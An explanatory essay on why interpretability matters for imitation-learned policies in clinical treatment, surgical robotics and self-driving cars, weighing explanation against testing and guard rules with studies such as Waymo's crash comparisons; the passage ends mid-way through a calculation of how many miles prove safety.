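# Why interpretability matters for imitation-learned policies in medical treatment and self-driving vehicles

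## Learning to treat patients and to drive by copying experts

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to act from records of what skilled people did. In medicine, the records come from hospital databases and show clinicians' choices of drugs, scans or machine settings. In driving, they come from people driving cars fitted with cameras and other sensors. Nobody has written down good treatment or good driving as a formula that a computer could maximise, but hospitals and car fleets record examples of both every day, which is largely why both fields turned to imitation. The trained system reproduces choices without giving reasons for them. Interpretability research studies how to find out which features of the patient or the street those choices depend on.

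A *policy* is a rule that maps present and past observations to an action, such as a drug dose or a path for the car. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of what an expert observed and did. *Demonstration accuracy* is how well a policy reproduces the expert's actions in demonstrations not used to train it.

### Two running examples

*Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2024) models whether clinicians prescribe antibiotics to patients in intensive care. It uses data on 4,195 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, with up to six time steps per patient. At each step, the policy receives seven measurements (temperature, haematocrit, potassium, white blood cell count, blood pressure, heart rate and creatinine) and the patient's earlier measurements and prescriptions. It then outputs the probability that the clinician prescribed an antibiotic.

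In the driving example, the policy plans a trajectory, the positions and speeds that the car should reach over the next few seconds, and a separate controller works the wheel and pedals. Some policies output the controls directly. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, built a small policy of this kind in CARLA, a driving simulator. Twenty times a second it receives the last quarter-second of camera images, laser range readings, the car's own motion and 25 points along the lane ahead, and it returns throttle, brake and steering. The released version learned from an expert only in a loose sense, because its demonstrations came from the simulator's autopilot, a program with direct access to the state of the simulated world.

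| | Ordering antibiotics | Planning a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Vital signs, laboratory values and treatment so far, hours or a day apart | Camera and laser readings, own speed and route, many times a second |
| Action | Prescribe or not; in other tasks, a dose or a machine setting | Positions and speeds for the next few seconds, or the controls themselves |
| Expert | The clinicians who treated the recorded patients | Human drivers or, in simulation, an autopilot |
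| Trying a policy out | Only on patients, who bear the risk | In simulation, then on a closed track, then on the road with a safety driver |

The two fields differ most in the last row. In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) studied children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine that supports a failing heart or failing lungs. They consider it neither ethical nor practical to test new strategies on such patients. They had 78 patient records to learn from, and because the records did not include timestamped clinician actions, the researchers inferred them. For example, if a child's arterial oxygen pressure changed by more than 25 mmHg from one hour to the next, they labelled the change as a clinician's adjustment. A child's oxygen can also change on its own, so some of the "expert actions"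 in a dataset like this may not reflect a clinician's decision.

Surgical robots fall somewhere in between, because engineers can simulate an operating room better than they can simulate a patient's response to a drug. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms before moving them* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Mathias Unberath uses digital replicas of operating rooms to test how a robot handles unfamiliar situations before it enters a physical one.

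### What the training maximises

The plainest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which treats the expert's action as the right answer to a prediction problem. Its objective is

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t^i \mid o_t^i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and $i$ identifies one of them, such as one patient's stay or one drive. Demonstration $i$ has $T_i$ time steps, and $t$ is one of those steps. The observation $o_t^i$ is what the record holds up to that step, and $a_t^i$ is the action the expert then took. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\theta$ is its adjustable numbers, of which Kieto's network has 1,358,211. $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to action $a$ given observation $o$. $\hat{\theta}$ is the value of $\theta$ that makes the expression after $\arg\max$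 as large as possible.

The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum and penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the clinician ordered antibiotics and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds about −0.1 to the total. A probability of 0.1 would add about −2.3. For a yes-or-no action, maximising this sum is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss that Deuschel and colleagues used. For a continuous action such as steering, the policy is usually trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the expert's action, which is equivalent to assuming that the expert's steering follows a bell curve of fixed width centred on the output.

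The formula does not include outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered or the car arrived, and it weighs an expert's worst decision as much as the best one. It also does not account for why a feature predicts the action. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to remove the appendix from rabbits. They left the opening of the instrument's jaw out of the policy's inputs because a policy given that input learned to keep closing the jaw on the basis that it was already closed. Researchers use the term *causal confusion* when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. A related problem is the *unobserved confounder*, something that influenced both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome but was never recorded.

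*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward, a number that scores each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches by trial and error for the policy that collects the most of it. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, starts from the expert's behaviour and searches for a reward under which that behaviour would collect at least as much, on average, as any alternative. From drivers who keep well away from cyclists, such a method might recover a penalty for passing close to them, which a planner could then apply on streets where none of those drivers had been. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so every practical method needs another principle for choosing among the candidates. It must also estimate what other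 policies would have led to, which is hard to do in a hospital. A recovered reward is easier to read than a million network weights, but it remains a guess about the expert's aims.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Demonstration accuracy comes from *open-loop* testing: the policy receives recorded observations, the tester compares its outputs with the expert's actions, and no output changes what comes next. In *closed-loop* testing the policy's action takes effect, in a simulator or in the world, and the next observation follows from it. The difference matters because a policy's own small errors can carry it into situations that the expert never demonstrated. Kieto gives the standard bound, which goes back to work by Ross and Bagnell:

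$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi^*) + O(T^2 \varepsilon)$$

$J$ is the expected total penalty over a run (for collisions, say, or time spent out of lane), $\pi^*$ is the expert, $T$ is the number of decisions, and $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error rate in situations the expert visited. $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant multiple of". $T$ is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of up to $T$ decisions, and the policy may then go wrong at every remaining step. At 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive has $T = 1{,}200$. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, isolated mistakes would average 0.12 per drive, whereas $T^2\varepsilon$ is 144.

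That is a worst case, and policies often do much better. Kieto's policy drove for hours without a collision on roads with no other traffic, though Kieto describes this as an observation from the author's own runs, not a measured result. In the same study, the average steering error was 0.013, on a scale from −1 to 1, for moments held out of training, but Kieto does not count this as evidence that the policy can drive.

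Yee and colleagues compared 31 policy designs in a simulator, with 16 closed-loop episodes for each. As they let training alter more of the network that processes the camera image, the error on held-out demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of episodes in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. Part of that rise occurred because the safest design never closed its jaws on tissue and so had less opportunity to cause harm. Yet among the designs that did grasp tissue, the share still rose from 19% to 69% while the held-out error kept improving. The result shows that choosing a policy by its accuracy on demonstrations alone can select a dangerous one. Because the sample was small and the setting was a simulated rabbit, it does not show that safety usually worsens as accuracy improves.

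Accuracy can overstate even how well a policy copies experts. Clinicians leave most ECMO settings unchanged in most hours, so a policy that always predicts "no change" scores well but misses every intervention. Driving data can be similarly unbalanced, and 89% of the training windows in Kieto's data show straight driving. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of action equal weight, however rare. Deuschel and colleagues use a ranking score, the chance that the policy assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen step with a prescription than to one without. Random guessing scores 0.5, and their best black-box network reached 0.84 on antibiotics. Both scores measure resemblance to clinicians better than accuracy does, but they are still open-loop.

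### Where such systems stand in 2026

Driverless cars are now an ordinary commercial service in parts of the United States. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, had opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Tesla has started a robotaxi service in Austin, and the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide run paid services outside the United States (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*).

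None of this shows how much the cars' driving depends on imitation learning. Much newer work is called *end-to-end driving*, in which one trained network turns sensor input into a planned trajectory, replacing separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. The label doesn't specify how the network is trained. Kapse (2026) explains in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that it may learn by imitation, by reinforcement learning, or by imitation first and then reinforcement learning to refine the result. For Waymo, Tesla and their Chinese rivals, the share of imitation is best treated as unknown, and their ride counts are evidence about whole vehicles, including any hand-written rules they use.

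Research systems are easier to classify. NVIDIA trained PilotNet, a network that turned camera images into steering commands, to imitate human drivers. It added artificially shifted and rotated views to teach the network to recover when it drifted off course. Kieto's policy uses only behavioural cloning, with no safety controller to filter its actions.

Treatment policies are much further from use. The antibiotic and ECMO studies are retrospective, so the researchers predicted decisions that clinicians had already made and did not use any policy to treat patients. The ECMO team presents its best model as a strong baseline for modelling clinicians' behaviour and a first step towards decision support.

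Among medical uses of imitation learning, surgery has gone furthest towards physical action. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot on eight pig gallbladders, outside the animal, that were not used in training. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention. A high-level policy gives instructions in ordinary language, and a low-level policy turns them into movements. The robot learned almost entirely by imitation. According to the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the training set contained roughly 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some of these, the demonstrator deliberately put the robot into a failed position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover.

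Press coverage overstated the result. Observador's *Estudo. Robô realiza a primeira cirurgia realista sem ajuda humana* (2025) describes the removal of a gallbladder as a sequence of 17 tasks, which the robot performed more slowly than a surgeon would, but the experiments covered only the clipping and cutting part of the operation. In Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, Axel Krieger, who led the work, calls it a proof of concept, and a complete autonomous operation is still among the team's next steps. The robot succeeded in all eight attempts, but an exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends down to 63%.

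Yee and colleagues later tested imitation learning on live rabbits. They trained their final policy on 849 demonstrations from four rabbits and ran it on four others, where it completed the appendectomy in three. In the fourth, a controller that guards the robot's joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The policy learned its movements entirely by imitation, but the surgeon told it by keypress which phase of the operation it was in, because the software meant to recognise the phase agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of control steps. The robot could also use the electric cutting current only when hand-written rules allowed it. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) studies a more modest task, following the surgeon's suture as an assistant would, and includes a live trial with a surgeon and robot working together.

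### Kinds of explanation and the people who want them

A simple policy for antibiotics might multiply each of the seven measurements by a fixed weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. A person can read from the weights how much a higher white cell count raises the chance of an order. Such a policy is *interpretable by construction* because people can read the decision rule itself. A large neural network has no comparably readable rule, so people apply a separate method after training to produce *post-hoc explanations*. For instance, LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around a single case, and SHAP divides the credit for one output among the input features.

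A policy can be only partly interpretable. In the one that Deuschel and colleagues propose, a neural network uses the patient's history to generate new weights at each step, and a plain weighted sum then determines the decision. A clinician can see exactly how today's temperature affects today's decision, but would have to understand the network to explain why temperature was weighted differently yesterday.

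An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what actually produced the policy's action. For example, if an explanation attributes an antibiotic order to a fever, lowering only the temperature in the policy's input should make the order less likely. If the probability barely changes, and drops only when yesterday's prescription is deleted from the input, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible to a doctor. An explanation of a bad policy can still be faithful if it accurately describes the policy's bad reasons.

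The gallbladder robot's instructions are a good test of the definition. Its high-level policy issues instructions such as "move the left gripper closer to me", which the low-level policy takes as input. The instruction is arguably a faithful account of what the robot is attempting because it helps produce the movement, unlike a caption written afterwards. It doesn't explain what in the camera image led to the instruction.

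Which explanations are useful also depends on who needs them. A developer has time and full access to the network, and looks for faults across thousands of cases before release. The ECMO study, for example, fitted small decision trees to find the patient states in which each model departed from the clinicians. For one model's adjustments of oxygen concentration, a cluster of disagreements occurred when the concentration was above 36% and had recently changed little. A developer could start by examining those cases. The study goes too far when it infers that the features in these trees mislead the model, because the trees show where the model and the clinicians disagree but not why.

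A supervisor, such as the clinician at the bedside or the safety driver in the car, must decide quickly, in a single case, whether to overrule the policy. In the rabbit experiments, the surgeon could take back control at any moment, but the policy operated for only 15 to 34 seconds per run, which is too short a time to read a table of weights.

After something goes wrong, an investigator asks about one past action. The answer has to concern the version of the policy that was running at the time and the inputs it received, so it depends on which logs were kept. Kapse points out that engineers can trace a malfunction in a modular driving system to the module at fault, such as a perception module that misclassified a traffic light. An end-to-end network has no separate modules to inspect, and an investigator who wants to know whether it detected the light at all may have only a post-hoc explanation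 to rely on.

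## The case for understanding a policy before relying on it

A policy can score well on demonstrations for good reasons or bad ones, and the score doesn't distinguish them. The strongest case for understanding a policy first has five premises:

1. Many different policies match the same demonstrations.
2. In use, a policy meets situations that the demonstrations lack, and there the matching policies act differently.
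3. Testing cannot cover those situations.
4. An explanation can show which of the matching policies training produced.
5. People can act on what the explanation shows, by repairing the policy, restricting its use or overruling it.

The first three premises describe a danger, and the last two offer a remedy. A critic can accept that the danger is real and still reject the remedy, for instance because explanations of large networks may be unreliable. A critic who thinks testing can cover enough situations has much less need for a remedy.

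### How the argument works

Many policies can match the same records. Suppose a policy decides whether to order antibiotics from seven measurements, each coded as normal or abnormal. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations. If the records contain 100 of them, and clinicians always made the same choice for the same combination, a policy can reproduce every recorded decision and make either choice in each of the other 28. That leaves $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, policies with perfect demonstration accuracy. Real measurements take far more than two values, and nobody expects a perfect match, so the true number of candidates is even larger.

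Most of these policies are absurd. Learning algorithms tend to favour some kinds of policy over others, but nobody designed that tendency with patients in mind. The learned policy may also vary from one training run to the next. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, repeat a warning from earlier work that different training processes can give different results on the same data.

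One candidate policy for the antibiotics task might respond to fever and white cell count, while another mostly repeats yesterday's prescription. Because a course of antibiotics lasts for days, both would agree with the clinician at most recorded steps. But in the records, yesterday's prescription came from a clinician who had examined the patient. Once the policy places the orders, yesterday's prescription is its own earlier output, so the repeating policy may prolong a mistaken course because it started one.

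A change of equipment can also reveal differences between two policies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites a network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's anatomy. A network like that can lose accuracy when a hospital buys new machines. This one was a diagnostic model, but an imitation-learned treatment policy trained on hospital records could pick up similar shortcuts.

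Testing cannot cover all the new situations a policy may meet in either field, but for different reasons. Developers can test a driving policy millions of times in simulation, but weather, road layout and other people's behaviour combine in more ways than anyone can try. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, lists this among the reasons for wanting explanations. In medicine, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, consider experimenting with treatment policies both unethical and impractical. Someone also has to think of a situation before testing it. Explanations can help with this, as well as make up for gaps in testing. For example, a developer who learns that a policy relies on yesterday's prescription knows to test it on cases where that prescription was wrong.

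An explanation only has to distinguish between the candidate policies that matter, not describe the whole policy. For the two antibiotics policies, knowing whether the output changes when yesterday's prescription is deleted from the input would suffice. The explanation must also be faithful, which Agents Lab's *Cars that Explain* requires of every explanation, whatever its audience, and it must hold outside the recorded cases. A summary fitted only to the policy's outputs on recorded patients could be nearly the same for both candidates, because their outputs on those patients are nearly the same.

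The last premise is that people can act on an explanation. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the example of a car that misreads a 35 mph sign as 85 mph because of a small black sticker. If the dashboard displayed the supposed limit as the car sped up, a passenger might notice the mistake and press an emergency stop button. This explanation is easy to use because it is short and the passenger probably has some idea of the real limit. But they also note that a takeover usually lasts only a few seconds. Many explanations would take longer than that to read. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, want explanations that help a safety driver anticipate failures, and they tried theirs on a real car, including in tests with a cyclist. Developers can also use an explanation to decide what data to collect or what to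 retrain.

### Being able to say why a policy acted

A separate premise, based on accountability, is that whoever deploys a policy must be able to say why it acted as it did. It does not depend on the other five. Even if tests had established that a driving policy crashes much less often than people do, someone it injured could still ask why the car hit them, and the low crash rate would not explain why. Khen Elimelech of King's College London makes a similar point in The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?*, saying that failure statistics can be used to estimate the chance of another failure but not to establish why a car made a specific error. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, also connect accountability with being called "to account".

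Atakishiyev and colleagues illustrate the premise with the "Molly problem". An unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it. Investigators must work out whether the car made a faulty decision or the girl stepped out unexpectedly. The paper argues that only an accurate log of the car's actions and explanations could help them. That seems too strong, because ordinary sensor recordings could show where the girl was and when the car braked. Investigators would still need the explanations to learn why the car had not braked sooner.

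In a doctoral thesis, Atakishiyev (2024) writes that driving systems "must justify their actions". This is a higher standard than explaining them, since a faithful explanation of a bad decision may be the best evidence that the decision was unjustified.

Different questions put each of these premises to the test:

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Many policies match the same demonstrations and differ elsewhere | Does matching human drivers, or matching clinicians, show what a policy has learned? |
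| Testing cannot cover the new situations | How far can developers rely on testing and guard rules instead? |
| An explanation can show which policy training produced | Can a policy be readable and still match the experts? Do explanations of black-box policies tell the truth? |
| People can act on the explanation | Do explanations help the people who supervise a policy? |
| Whoever deploys a policy must be able to say why it acted | What must deployers explain to regulators, investigators and courts? |

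### Why imitation makes the case sharper

Much of this argument applies to any complicated predictive model, but it is more pressing for imitation because the model predicts an expert's choice. If a model predicts which patients will develop sepsis, the later course of the illness shows whether it was right. A cloned treatment policy predicts what the clinician will do, so the clinician's action shows whether the prediction was correct but not whether the treatment was appropriate.

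Engineers normally check a controller against a written specification of what it should do. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, organises software development around a "V-model", in which each level of requirements has corresponding tests. Learned driving functions fit poorly into this scheme. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, found that existing safety standards gave no specific guidance for designing AI-based functions and did not explicitly define acceptance criteria for them.

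A team that uses behavioural cloning works from recordings of behaviour instead of written requirements. The recordings might show hundreds of drivers slowing down beside a parked ice-cream van, but nobody has written down that a car should slow down there, by how much, or to avoid what danger. The team can measure whether the policy behaves like those drivers, but someone has to examine the policy itself to find out whether it slows for the van, for children nearby or for the narrowed road. An expert who can read the learned rule can at least judge whether to endorse it, which partly makes up for not having specified it beforehand.

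Reinforcement learning can have the same problem, since a written reward can also misstate what people want. Zablocki includes the mismatch between training objectives and real-world goals among the reasons for explaining driving models. But people can read a written reward and argue about it, whereas clinical imitation has no written reward to examine. Pace and colleagues treat the clinician's reward as inaccessible.

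Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, but that reward may not supply the missing specification. Kenny and colleagues used this method to train a motion planner on 80 hours of expert driving. The planner chooses the candidate trajectory with the highest "reward", which measures how closely the trajectory resembles what a human driver would do. This reward has no separate, inspectable term for keeping clear of cyclists. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) also argue in *Explaining by Imitating*, which first appeared in 2021, that a reward gives little information about why a clinician took a particular action at a particular step, because it describes the task as a whole.

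Traffic laws and maximum drug doses give these policies a partial written specification, and a tester can check any policy against them. These rules leave open most of what distinguishes good driving or good treatment from merely permissible conduct, and the policy learns that part from experts.

### Readable policies or explained black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, accepts the danger but rejects post-hoc explanation as the remedy. She argues that an explanation that reproduced a black box perfectly would be equal to it and make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user may have no way of knowing when. Even an explanation that reproduces almost all of the outputs may rely on entirely different features. The first premise therefore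 applies to explanations too, since many of them can match the same policy, just as many policies can match the same clinicians.

Rudin also objects to black boxes because people often have to combine a model's output with information the model lacks. Her example is a judge using a risk score that omits the seriousness of the current crime. A clinician may similarly know something that is missing from the patient's record. If the model is a visible weighted sum, the clinician can see that it omits this fact and judge how far to adjust the result, but a black box gives no such guidance. Adding a second model to explain the black box can also make faults more work to find, because developers then have to troubleshoot both.

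Rudin would use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of if-then rules or point scores like those doctors already use. She calls it a "myth" that such models must be less accurate, partly because analysts who understand a model can find mistakes in the data, correct them and train a better one. She concedes that readable models take more computation and expert effort to build, but thinks the effort is worthwhile when mistakes are serious. She attributes some of the resistance to these models to commercial incentives, since companies can profit from a secret model without bearing the consequences of its individual errors.

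Rudin's main proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The effect of either rule depends largely on whether such alternatives exist. Rudin's claim that they do is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, a description that fits laboratory values much better than camera images. For computer vision, she claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy. Her main proposal might therefore constrain an antibiotics policy but not an end-to-end driving network.

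Other supporters of interpretability are less optimistic about accuracy. Pace and colleagues write that making a policy readable often means it matches the experts' actions less well. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a "safety-explainability trade-off" in driving, in which engineers can trace errors more easily in a modular system but an end-to-end network may perform better overall. They would keep the network and explain it with both built-in and post-hoc methods. But calling this a trade-off with *safety* assumes that measured performance is a good guide to safety, and the first three premises are reasons to doubt that.

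### Explaining the clinician or explaining the machine

Researchers in clinical policy learning often want to understand how clinicians make decisions. Medical practice varies between regions and institutions, and Hüyük and colleagues imitate clinicians in order to audit their decisions. The resulting policy does not need to treat patients. Pace and colleagues also want to understand clinicians' decisions, and hope that readable models of practice will help people compare strategies of care, write guidelines and eventually build decision support with clinicians.

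Whether the policy would behave well in new situations matters less for an audit. But if many policies match the same clinicians, a readable one may match them while relying on features the clinicians ignored. Reading the policy shows what it responds to, while a claim about the clinicians' own reasons needs further evidence. Hüyük and colleagues look for the most plausible account of the recorded behaviour within one family of models, but a model from another family might fit about as well.

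The two groups also disagree about what the reader should see. Hüyük and colleagues model a clinician's changing beliefs about the patient's underlying condition, and allow those beliefs to be biased. A strong belief that a patient has mild cognitive impairment might lead to a particular follow-up test. Pace and colleagues object that this doesn't make clear how observations lead to actions. They prefer decision trees that branch on actual measurements, partly because many clinical guidelines already take that form. An auditor interested in misdiagnosis might want the beliefs, while a clinician checking a recommendation would probably find the measurements more useful.

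### Engineering, supervision and law in driving

Driving researchers usually have deployment in mind, and they connect explanation with functional safety. Atakishiyev and colleagues list a lack of interpretability as one of four safety problems with machine learning in vehicles, alongside unstable training, incomplete training data and error rates of uncertain reliability. On this view, an unexplained decision is an engineering problem even if passengers trust the car.

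*Explainability in Automated Driving* criticises existing algorithmic methods for describing cause and effect in a vehicle's decisions while ignoring the psychology of the driver who supervises it. A complete causal account might satisfy an engineer but overwhelm a driver, while a simple message might reassure the driver without accurately describing how the vehicle made its decision.

Marco Sanchi, a legal researcher at the University of Bologna, argues that the European Union should make explainability a design requirement for autonomous vehicles and revise its laws accordingly. In his 2026 doctoral thesis on what he calls systemic explainability, he criticises legal scholars for treating explanation as a technical matter outside the law. He argues that how companies design and share explanations helps determine people's rights and obligations, who bears which risks, and who answers for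 harm. He therefore wants the EU to act before these questions are settled by default as the technology develops.

Sanchi and Rudin both want binding rules. Rudin's main proposal would prohibit some black boxes, while Sanchi's would require vehicles to be explainable. Rudin warns that a legal right to an explanation may achieve little if the law does not specify whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful. Her examples concern other automated decisions, but the warning applies equally to cars. If the law did not require faithful explanations, a manufacturer could comply by supplying a plausible account of each manoeuvre, even if that account did not describe what produced it.

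## The case for relying on testing and guard rules instead

Critics of the demand for interpretability would instead test how the policy behaves and set fixed limits on its actions to guard against dangers the tests might miss. Medicine and transport both offer precedents. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and regulators approve vehicles largely on how they behave.

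### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the medical version of this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and had prescribed lithium for mood disorders for half a century without being certain how it worked. London thinks the demand for explainable algorithms suits a field like structural engineering better than medicine. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will bear its load because they know the relevant causes almost completely. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, and an experienced clinician's judgement about an unusual patient often rests on associations that the clinician could not spell out.

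London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials proved them wrong. He worries that people may make similar mistakes with readable models by taking the associations in them for causes. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if nobody has shown that their benefits outweigh the lost accuracy.

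London disagrees with supporters of interpretability about the lesson of a famous example. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana's team concluded that they should use a more transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and misleading only if a hospital uses it to decide who needs that care. He would therefore approve an algorithm for one stated task, check it on data from varied settings, compare it with current care in a prospective trial, and keep auditing it afterwards.

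That is a demanding standard for an imitation-learned treatment policy. Neither the antibiotic study nor the ECMO study included a prospective trial, so London's argument does not yet support using those policies. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trials, whereas a hospital can retrain a policy or change the equipment that supplies its inputs after the trial has ended. Other philosophers have reversed the charge of lethal prejudice, arguing that patients may sometimes do better with a less accurate model that clinicians can interpret, but a trial could settle that question too.

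*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes a narrower argument, about explanations of single decisions. A heat map, for example, can mark the part of a chest X-ray that most influenced a network's diagnosis of pneumonia. The marked area may include the diseased tissue, but it can also include the edge of the heart or a texture produced by the scanner, and the map does not show which of these mattered. The doctor has to guess, and will probably guess that the network used the same features a doctor would have used.

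Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanations cannot justify a decision about an individual patient, and recommend relying instead on thorough validation, both at the hospital where a model was developed and elsewhere. They find explanations more useful for developing and auditing models, where one wrong explanation among thousands does less harm. Rudin also distrusts post-hoc explanations, but would replace black-box models with readable ones rather than test them more thoroughly. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits criticisms of this kind and still defends explanation. Experiments on misleading explanations provide evidence relevant to this disagreement.

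### The crash record of one driverless fleet

The best evidence for the testing view comes from Waymo's cars. Waymo's researchers published their first large comparison with human drivers in 2024, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the results. A second peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the work to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied similar methods to all its driverless miles through June 2026. The main outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It uses Waymo's published mileage but its own classification of the crashes.

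| Analysis | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's researchers, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human crash rates from earlier research | 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury; 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, weighted towards where Waymo drives | 82% fewer crashes with an injury; 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |
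| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways | 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to police; 81% fewer with an injury |

Over the 271.3 million miles Waymo's cars have driven, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars had about three. For crashes with any injury, the figures are roughly 1,020 and 180, a reduction of 82%. Waymo raises the human figure for these crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

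Teoh and colleagues had the opposite problem, because federal rules made companies report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. They read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, driverless Waymos had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The judgement is subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but no advantage in Austin, where the sample was small.

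Some of the advantage has little to do with driving skill. In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo was empty, so there were fewer people to injure. However, Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo responds by citing a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than recent human-driven models.

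According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety figures can work as public relations and play down unusual cases. A system with a low average accident rate can still have a specific fault that appears only in rare conditions, and an explanation might expose that kind of fault.

The results also come from one company. Other operators do not publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate comparable rates, and open-source software has done far worse. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. The software had 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests showed that the system was dangerous and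 revealed previously unknown unsafe situations, without anyone having to interpret its decisions. This favours testing, though it is easier to show that a system is dangerous than to rule out rare faults in a good one.

### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can have a clean record by luck. If a fleet's true rate is $r$ deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

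$$P(0) = e^{-rn}$$

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, in a widely cited calculation from 2016, took the American human rate to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does better, it must drive so far without a death that a fleet with the human rate would manage the same no more than 5% of the time:

$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

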